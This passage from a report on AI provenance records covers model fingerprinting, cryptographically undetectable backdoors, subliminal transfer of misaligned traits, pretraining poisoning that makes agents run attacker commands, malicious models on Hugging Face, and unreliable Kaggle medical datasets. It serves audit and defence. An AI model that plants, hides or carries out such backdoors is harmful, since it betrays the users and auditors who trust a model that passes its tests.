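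VAIL's tool also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for the models built on NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so the tool may be detecting an influence that weights don't show. If so, behavioural comparison could detect some of the distillation that weight comparison misses. But Chang and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the catalogues. They also relied on NVIDIA's documentation to know which answers were right, so the study supports using fingerprints to check records more than it supports using them to replace records.

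### Hiding a model's ancestry

A publisher who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder its internal units and adjust the connections to match. This moves the weights without changing the model's behavior. Bin Adil and Aamir say that this defeats three of their four measures. The reordering does not change singular values, and a model that matches on those alone would be suspicious.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that almost always defeated most of the fingerprinting methods tested, with little loss in the models' usefulness. The method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) did better in its developers' own test. The simulated attacker knew the whole method and trained a model for 1,000 steps to stop resembling its parent. The resemblance fell only to a limited extent on 200 text samples that the owner had kept hidden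 from the attacker. An attacker who trained the model for much longer might still succeed.

A model's ancestry can therefore often be recovered when nobody has tried to hide it, and sometimes when somebody has. This is an exception to the premise that a model's history cannot be determined from the finished model. It matters less for security and safety audits, where auditors often need to know what somebody did to the model.

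### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

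To define the problem exactly, write h for an honestly trained model, h̃ for one with a backdoor, and +1 and −1 for approval and rejection. The key turns any application x into a very similar one, x′, for which the model gives the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart. More precisely, for every efficient test D that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

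|P(D(h) = 1) − P(D(h̃) = 1)|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited computing power might still succeed.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that a tester cannot detect by only sending the model inputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. The trainer adds a small signature checker that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the model's answer. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the change.

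A tester with the model's weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main result covers testers who have the weights, but it applies to a narrower class of models. One is a simple network that computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ from data, but a dishonest trainer can draw gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but is built around a secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts each expression gᵢ · x + bᵢ by about one half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the decision.

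Here the tester can have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still be unable to tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

These results don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial language model. The networks in the second result have one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work at least as well as the backdoor. The key therefore gives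 its owner no real advantage.

Their own construction fixes this for a class of deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling them apart. The trainer can change an input a great deal with almost no effect on the output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can do this efficiently. The construction applies only to networks whose first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, whose inputs are whole numbers, and whose later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much.

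Attackers who can only poison the training labels are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn a trigger rule from poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models, attackers installed a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both scored about 50%, which is chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't help find the first one.

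Which parts of the process a dishonest insider could reach therefore matters to an auditor. An insider who controlled the weights or the random numbers might have planted a backdoor with cryptographic protection, which control of the labels alone would not have allowed. The auditor may not be able to tell from the weights alone who had access to what.

A record can reveal the random-number attack only if it establishes how the random numbers were generated. The dishonest trainer uses the right code on the right data, so an accurate record of both would miss the attack. Listing the numbers wouldn't help either, because they look random, and the trainer's own statement that they were random would be weak evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, or that the trainer could prove they were drawn correctly.

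The bank could also weaken some backdoors without detecting them, by adding random noise to several copies of each application and averaging the model's answers, so that small changes no longer flip the decision. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer can also give a model an unwanted trait by accident. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

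In the main experiment, researchers instructed a language model to love owls and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that did not fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The resulting "student" had a substantially stronger preference for owls than the original model, although its training data contained only numbers. Its preference was also stronger than that of a control student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction, so training on numbers in general doesn't explain it.

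Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The team removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but the student of a misaligned teacher still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples themselves.

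The effect depends on whether the teacher and student descend from the same model. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences through numbers to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a teacher and student started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

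*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) separately tests whether the teacher and student must share a base model, using three animals and 5,000 answers per result. Students based on Qwen named the favourite animal of their Olmo-based teachers no more often after training than before. The share of answers naming the animal fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats, from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 8.4% to 2.6% for tigers. When Olmo-based students learned from Qwen-based teachers, the share rose by 0.2 percentage points for cats and 1.3 for dogs, and fell by 5.1 for tigers.

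Nature published a version of Cloud and colleagues' work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The paper concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from and how developers made them, as well as how the models behave. The tentative wording seems right, because a preference for owls is easy to test for if someone thinks to check, and because the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave the teacher model a strong trait.

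Inspection of the weights has also improved since then. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student model's weights, without access to the training data. The method needs the student's base model for comparison, so an auditor has to identify that model first, which *modelDNA* can often do. Identifying the teacher that generated the data would be much harder, because comparing weights would show only that the teacher and student share a base model, and a popular base model may have thousands of descendants.

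### Whether testing is enough

Some people would say that a model's history doesn't matter if the model behaves well. A missed abnormal result harms a patient wherever the training data came from, and a good test should measure how often the model misses one.

An auditor can test some models completely. If a model takes ten yes-or-no answers and always gives the same output for the same input, there are only 1,024 possible inputs, and an auditor can try them all. A language model accepts more possible texts than anyone could test. If it passes a million randomly chosen tests, the auditor can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in a million inputs of that kind. But this doesn't show how often it would fail against an attacker who knows which input to choose.

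Tests can also be poor measures of ordinary behaviour. In the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, AI safety researchers from 11 countries note that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and that simple design choices can greatly change the results of tests of a system's values (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Some audit questions are about how the firm trained the model, rather than how the model behaves. If a patient withdrew permission for the hospital to use their letter, the auditor needs to know whether the firm trained on it, even if the model never repeats any of it.

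The opposite objection is that records are not enough to establish how a model behaves. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of AI and blockchain technology, argue that even exact knowledge of the training data is not enough to determine a model's behaviour, because the training procedure and the computing environment also affect it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' attack, for example, the honest and dishonest trainers use the same data and procedure but different random numbers.

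This is a strong argument against relying on a list of datasets. It is weaker against a provenance record, which should also cover the procedure and environment. But Allen and colleagues add that even someone who knows the full process often can't check the weights against it, because training rarely repeats exactly. Even an exact repeat would only produce another copy of the model, which would still need testing.

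Records are most useful for deciding what to test and how far to trust a good result. Suppose the firm in the hospital example had used another model to write extra training letters, and that model later turned out to give harmful advice. If the record shows that both models came from the same base model, the auditor has a specific reason to test the firm's model for harmful advice, even if every letter looks normal. The tests are still necessary, because a shared base model shows only that the trait could have passed on. If the base models were unrelated, subliminal learning is much less of a concern, though the letters could still contain ordinary mistakes. Without the record, the auditor might not know that another model was used.

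## How records help trace a security compromise

An attacker can tamper with a model's data, with the software that trains or runs it, or with the finished weights. Stokes and colleagues consider all three. An attacker might alter a face-recognition dataset so that the trained system accepts the attacker as an authorised user, hide a flaw in a package that the training code relies on, or change the weights after an uncompromised training run. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists several attacks on the training framework PyTorch, some of them through packages it depends on, and cites press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

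Before training, a developer with provenance records can refuse any dataset, package or base model that lacks a valid signature or doesn't match its recorded hash. If the hash a supplier recorded at hand-over differs from the one the developer recorded on loading the file, the file changed between those two points, and investigators can focus on that period. Once investigators identify a bad artefact, they can use the records to find the models that descend from it.

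### How little poison is enough

Developers would probably notice an attack that required replacing a large part of a training set, even without records. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

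The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the clean and poisoned documents were about the same length, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250.

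The team chose gibberish, a narrow behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure in a base model. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. But further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team also did not test whether backdoors survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

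Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to make the models issue a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models had almost the same benchmark scores, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

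The amount of poison made a large difference in these experiments. In single runs with the rare trigger, the figure was 20.0% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned (about 500,000 documents) and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. An amount of text that reliably made a base model produce gibberish therefore had only a weak effect on a finished agent, at least with this trigger, so 250 documents should not be treated as a general threshold.

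The share of poisoned text also matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Damage of this kind grows with the share of poison and appears in ordinary tests, so it is less of a problem for an auditor than a hidden trigger.

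### Checking inputs before training

VAMP, the system that Stokes and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, makes checking part of the training process:

1. The creator of a dataset computes hashes of the data and labels, and puts them in a signed description called a manifest.
2. The same happens for the training software, including source code and packages.
3. Before training, the model builder checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifests.
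4. After training, the builder makes a manifest for the model, which can link to the manifests of everything that went into it.
5. Users check the model against its manifest before running it.

The signatures and hashes provide authentication, and an auditor can follow the links between manifests backwards or forwards to trace provenance. VAMP also records the manifests in a ledger, so outsiders have evidence that nobody has altered them since. It can hash fixed-size pieces of a large dataset separately, so a mismatch shows which piece changed.

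The alternative Stokes and colleagues had in mind was software that looks for statistical signs of poisoning, which misses some poisoned data and flags some clean data. A hash comparison is far more reliable, but it answers a narrower question. Stokes and colleagues write that the system's integrity is assured if all the datasets, software and models pass, but this is true only of changes made after the signing.

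Stokes and colleagues also assume that VAMP's own service, its ledger and the authorities that issue certificates are secure. They reason that the designers of these parts had security in mind, whereas public datasets rarely came with more than an MD5 hash (an older, weaker kind of hash) on a website.

### Finding every affected model

Suppose a data company filters a collection of forum posts and sells the result to two developers, who each train a base model on it. A year later, someone finds poisoned documents in the filtered posts. The records contain these entries:

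| Artefact | Recorded parents |
|---|---|
| Filtered posts | Forum posts |
| Alder, a base model | Filtered posts |
| Alder-Code, a fine-tuned model | Alder, code examples |
| Birch, a base model | Filtered posts, news articles |
| Birch-Help, a fine-tuned model | Birch, helpdesk transcripts |
| Cedar, a base model | Books |
| Mix, a merged model | Alder-Code, Cedar |

A forward query from the filtered posts finds Alder and Birch first, then Alder-Code and Birch-Help, and finally Mix. Cedar doesn't descend from the posts, so its users can keep using it. Without records, the owners would have to suspend all six models or guess which ones to suspend.

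If Birch's developer had recorded the news articles but forgotten the filtered posts, the same query would find only Alder, Alder-Code and Mix. Birch and Birch-Help would stay in service, possibly with a working backdoor, and nothing in the result would suggest that two models were missing.

Comparing weights wouldn't fill this gap, because Alder and Birch share only training data. If the missing entry were the link between Birch and Birch-Help, comparing weights could probably restore it. Developers who can't record everything should therefore probably prioritize the links between datasets and models.

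The gap also makes it harder to trace a problem back to its source. Investigators may at first know only that Mix and Birch-Help both misbehave after the same phrase. With the full record, they can see that the two models share exactly two ancestors, the filtered posts and the original forum posts. Comparing those datasets would show whether the poison was already in the original posts or was added during filtering. With Birch's entry incomplete, the two models appear to have no shared ancestors.

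Some models that the query finds may not have the backdoor. Fine-tuning or merging may have weakened it, so the owners could test each model before deciding whether to retrain it. Testing works best if they know the trigger. If they don't, a clean result is only weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, and withdrawing the model is safer.

The same query works for software if it starts from a compromised package version instead of a dataset. The records need to give exact version numbers, because "trained with PyTorch" would match a very large number of models.

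### Signing models on hubs

Many people download models from strangers, and a record is of little use to them if somebody has replaced the file it describes. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that a researcher found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names. Hugging Face already let publishers sign their uploads, but the feature required them to look after their own secret keys, and fewer than 2% of the site's models used it.

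Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software without long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example from Google or Microsoft. Their computer creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about 10 minutes, that ties the public key to the account. The publisher signs the model's hash, and the signature goes into a public log. Users can then check that they have the file the account holder signed, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

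Hashing and signing a model takes little time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, the 27 GB Mistral-7B took about 1.5 seconds. The largest model tested, Llama-3.1-405B at about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

A publisher's signature also helps if someone breaks into the hub. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. An intruder who replaces a signed model can't sign the replacement in the publisher's name without also getting into the account used for signing. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could confirm publishers' identities themselves. That would be convenient, but it might weaken this protection, because someone who took over a publisher's hub account might then be able to sign as well.

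A signature doesn't show how a model was made, so Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers publish a short value computed from the whole list of training items. A developer could later prove that a given item was or wasn't on the list without revealing the others. Computing the value for 100 million items took 96 seconds. After a poisoning incident, a developer could use such proofs to show that known bad documents were not on the list. But a document with one changed character counts as a different item, and the proof doesn't show that the developer trained on the listed data.

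### Malicious models found in 2026

The security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious repositories from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads. The headline overstates the number of victims because, as Düzgün notes, one person can download a model several times.

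The German site KIberblick checked some of these findings three days later. Its *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, and reports that one of the files was still available under a different name on another hub, Ollama. KIberblick recognised the file because its SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had published. KIberblick did not repeat the scan, so Malspark is the only source for the claim that there were only five repositories.

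The hub has also hosted malicious models other than these five. All five were in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer, and the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal (2026) in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog had described a fake Llama model whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that in October, people who thought they were running the model Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for someone else, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no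 neural network.

Signatures would help against this sort of impersonation if users required them. They would have helped much less in the Malspark case, because the two accounts offered "uncensored" versions of models under their own names and could have signed every file.

The uploads from one of the two accounts also show the limits of comparing hashes. On 22 and 24 November, the account uploaded two models with an inactive Windows program hidden in each file. On 26 November, it changed a short script in the files so that the models would show users a command that started the program. A company that had downloaded the original version and recorded its hash would have noticed that the new version was different, but its own copy, which also contained the hidden program, would have passed every later hash check.

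Finding the copy on Ollama was a small example of tracing a model's descendants, and it worked because the copy was identical and so had the same hash. If someone had compressed the model again or fine-tuned it, the hash would have changed, and investigators would have needed a record of the new version's parent or a comparison of the weights.

### Data that were malicious from the start

The hardest case for provenance records is data that was poisoned before anyone recorded it. Suppose an attacker writes a few hundred posts on a public forum. A data company downloads them, records each page's address and date, hashes the files and signs the result. Everyone who handles the data afterward is honest and documents every step, so the signatures are valid and the hashes match. A developer who follows VAMP's procedure still trains on the poisoned posts.

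This is a realistic way to attack a model. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) find that attackers can also use public discussion pages, which are far more numerous and varied. They developed a method for estimating how much malicious content would survive developers' crawling and filtering of web data.

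A developer can still use the records to decide what to inspect. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, which is possible only if the developer knows where each document came from. They doubt that filtering is enough, because it would have to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, and the most effective ones they made read like ordinary technical writing. They consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does and require a person's approval for risky commands. They also argue that any assessment of an agent's security should include the provenance of its training text.

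Someone therefore has to discover the harm in another way, perhaps when an agent runs a strange command or a researcher recognises the posts. After that, a sufficiently detailed record is useful. If an entry lists only "web crawl", every model trained on that crawl comes under suspicion. With page addresses and dates, investigators can find everything else the developer took from the same forum, and every model trained on it. They can also clear some models. If the attacker started posting in March and a developer's crawl ended in January, those posts cannot have affected the developer's model.

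## How records show whether data suit a safety-critical use

Data can be unsafe to use even when nobody has attacked them. In the hospital example, the software firm tested its model on 1,000 letters held back from those the contractor had labelled. Suppose the contractor's staff had misunderstood their instructions and marked letters about abnormal blood tests as routine. The mistake would be in both the training and test letters, so a model that learned it would get a high score. The clinic could not tell from that score how often the model is right about patients, because the test only measures how often it agrees with the contractor.

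Testing on more letters from the same batch wouldn't help. To judge whether the model is safe, an auditor needs facts that can't be worked out from an accuracy score: whom the data describe, how the outcomes were measured, and whether the test cases are independent of the training cases.

### Patients and outcomes

Reviewers of medical prediction models often use PROBAST+AI, an assessment tool that includes a check on "applicability". *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* explains that this check concerns whether the patients, the measurements, and the definition and timing of the outcome match the model's intended use.

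Differences in how data were collected can change the answer even when both datasets are good. *Can a blood test predict stroke?*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, reports no clear association between C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, and later stroke in a large Canadian study of ageing, although other researchers found a strong link in UK Biobank. The two studies recruited people of different ages and identified strokes differently. A model that relied on this marker might work for one population and not the other. Both studies documented whom they recruited and how they counted strokes, so researchers can investigate why the results differ.

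*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, 70 of which used public benchmark datasets. All 70 built models that only detect disease a patient already has. Even if these models are accurate, their results can't support a claim that they warn patients years in advance.

A few lines of documentation can settle most of these questions. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries who had just had a stroke, and recorded whether they had died or become dependent six months later. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses the 11,749 patients who entered the trial up to March 1995 for training and the 7,686 who entered afterwards for testing. An auditor can see from these details that the data are unsuitable for predicting which healthy people will have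 a stroke, and that a model trained on patients from the early 1990s may be wrong about patients who receive newer treatments.

*i2b2-ML* describes a well-known diabetes dataset as 768 records from women of Pima Indian heritage aged 21 or over. A developer who reads this has a good reason not to use the dataset alone for a model meant for men. But documentation can also be wrong. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) reports a long-standing documentation error in a popular heart disease dataset.

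### Two datasets of unknown origin

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two datasets that users had uploaded to the website Kaggle, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Each row in these datasets is supposed to describe a patient. The researchers assessed both against the nine data provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, and found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to the researchers' university, QUT (2026).

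They nevertheless found 125 peer-reviewed studies that used either dataset to build prediction models. Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice, one was cited in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, including two stroke calculators that were still online. About 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

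The evidence of clinical use is uneven. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions one paper whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These are the developers' own statements, and they don't show how many patients were affected or whether any were harmed.

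The tables themselves looked suspicious because they contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual for data from real patients. Neither sign is conclusive, since two people can have the same age, sex and rounded measurements, and someone may have filled in missing values before uploading the file. A record of the preparation steps would have shown whether someone had carefully cleaned real data or made the data up, but there was none.

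In an earlier version of the paper, which Duke AI Health (2026) quotes, Gibson and colleagues called the patient data "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the abstract of the published version, they say only that nobody could verify the data's authenticity. The weaker claim is enough for a safety audit, because an auditor doesn't have to prove that data are fake before refusing to rely on them.

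Some developers did say where the stroke data came from. Retraction Watch reports that two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited prestigious healthcare organisations, clinical volunteers or electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts can't all be true of the same file. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, said most of the papers were "clearly lying".

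### What journals and Kaggle did

When the researchers raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for commenting on published papers, an author of one of the papers replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted that paper in April 2026 because its authors couldn't provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

By 10 July, according to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles that used the datasets. The publishers Elsevier and MDPI, which had together published 20 of the papers, had told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would do so. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) reprints a June retraction notice, which states that the authors had used the unverifiable datasets for both training and validation. The editors therefore had no independent result to rely on.

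Gibson and colleagues wanted Kaggle to remove both datasets, but Kaggle left them online. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on its users to describe where data came from, that the two datasets did not break its rules, and that synthetic datasets on the site are for benchmarking and development, not for medical decisions. Retraction Watch reports in *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* that in early July another group justified using the stroke dataset by saying that more than 100 articles had already used it, a figure the group took from the research that exposed the problem.

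Kaggle's distinction between benchmarking and medicine is reasonable. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) uses a copy of the stroke table, with faults added deliberately, to study tools for beginners, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the patients are real. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, the researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and they treat the records only as a benchmark. But such a warning has to stay with the data, because a doctor who opens a stroke calculator on a phone doesn't see the page from which its developer downloaded the table.

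Retraction Watch's headline about copyright refers to a different dataset, a collection of 1,024 photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. It included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, several other celebrities, and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by stroke. *Scientific Reports* had published a paper on a stroke-detection model trained on the collection, and retracted it on 29 June. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but that had no effect. He then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, which complained to Kaggle, and Kaggle removed the collection for copyright infringement.

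Barnett could trace the photographs with a reverse image search. No comparable search exists for a row containing an age, a glucose level and a smoking status, so tracing a table's origin depends much more on what its maker wrote down.

It also helps to know who made a dataset. In *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, Wolsink (2026) describes finding three papers that had used one of her datasets to test models for detecting lies from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The dataset contains no EEG recordings. The decision to retract came three days after a public comment.

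That is a single anecdote. The Kaggle cases show harm from missing records, which led to unreliable research that spread into reviews, a patent and apparently some clinics. But they are not a controlled comparison, so they don't measure how much safer a model becomes when its developer has good records. Measuring that would require comparing similar projects with and without records and following what happened to patients.

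### Chest scans in the pandemic

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 415 published tools in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 and concluded that none were fit for clinical use, as MIT Technology Review (2021) reported. Only 62 passed two standard checks of quality and reproducibility, according to IEEE Spectrum, and two of those were already in use in clinics.

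Sixteen of the 62 studies used scans of children's lungs as the healthy examples, without mentioning it in their methods, while the infected patients were adults. A model could therefore do well by learning to tell children from adults. Suppose that it does this perfectly and calls every adult infected:

| Test set | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 infected adults, 100 healthy children | 200 of 200 | 100% |
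| 100 infected adults, 100 healthy adults | 100 of 200 | 50% |

A test set split off from the original data gives the first result, while a hospital that tried the model on its own adult patients would get the second, with a false alarm for every healthy person. The ages of the patients in the original data, or even the name of the children's dataset, would have been enough to alert a reviewer.

Less obvious differences can also mislead a model. The blog post *Timeless AI stuff* quotes a report in *Nature* on two computer scientists at Kansas State University who took the X-rays from one COVID-19 study and kept only blank areas of background. A model trained on these areas could still identify the COVID-19 cases at a rate well above chance. The two groups of images presumably differed in how they were made. An auditor could look for that difference in a record of each image's scanner, hospital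 and processing steps.

Roberts and colleagues also warned about public datasets that combine other public datasets under new names. If one dataset contains another, a developer can train on the first and test on the second, mistakenly believing that the test is independent.

### Finding overlap with a lineage graph

Suppose a developer trains a model on Collection A and tests it on Collection B, which someone else published two years later. The records contain these entries:

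| Artefact | Recorded parents |
|---|---|
| Collection A | 1,000 scans from North Hospital |
| Collection B | 600 scans from Collection A, 400 scans from South Hospital |
| Training set | Collection A |
| Test set | Collection B |

A backward query from the training set finds Collection A and the North Hospital scans. A backward query from the test set finds both of these, plus Collection B and the South Hospital scans. Because the two sets share ancestors, some test scans may also be training scans. The shared ancestors don't prove this, because training and test sets split from one dataset without any overlap also share a parent. To find out which scans overlap, the auditor needs links between individual scans.

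In this example, the links show that 600 test scans are copies of training scans. Comparing hashes would have missed them if the publisher of Collection B had resized the images. The hospitals' patient identifiers show a further problem. Another 50 of the test scans are new pictures of people whose earlier scans are in the training set, and a model may recognise features of a particular patient's chest. That leaves 350 scans of new patients. Suppose the results are as follows:

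| Test scans | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of training scans | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| New scans of patients in the training set | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Scans of new patients | 350 | 266 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 899 | 89.9% |

The overall accuracy is the average of the three groups, weighted by their share of the test set:

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.76 = 0.899

The developer would report about 90% accuracy, but the best estimate for a new patient is 76%. The model would therefore be wrong for 24 of every 100 new patients, instead of about 10.

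Duplicates within a single table have the same effect. If a row appears twice and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training, then when one copy lands in the test set, the other has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. The duplicated observations in the Kaggle tables were therefore a problem even if the patients were real.

If the publisher of Collection B left Collection A out of the record, software can sometimes recover the missing link by comparing the images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) describes a search for copied brain scans in Kaggle collections, with two images counted as the same if their correlation reached 0.98. The researchers matched the copies to an older collection that includes patient identifiers, and released test sets without the duplicates. As the title indicates, the models' scores held up, so overlap doesn't always inflate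 a result much, but the researchers could know that only after finding the copies.

### Testing on new patients

Developers can test their models on new patients from somewhere else, which researchers call external validation. Such a test would have exposed the COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise children, and it could also make the origin of the training data much less important. If a stroke model predicts well for thousands of real people similar to those it will be used on, its accuracy for such people doesn't depend on whether the training patients existed.

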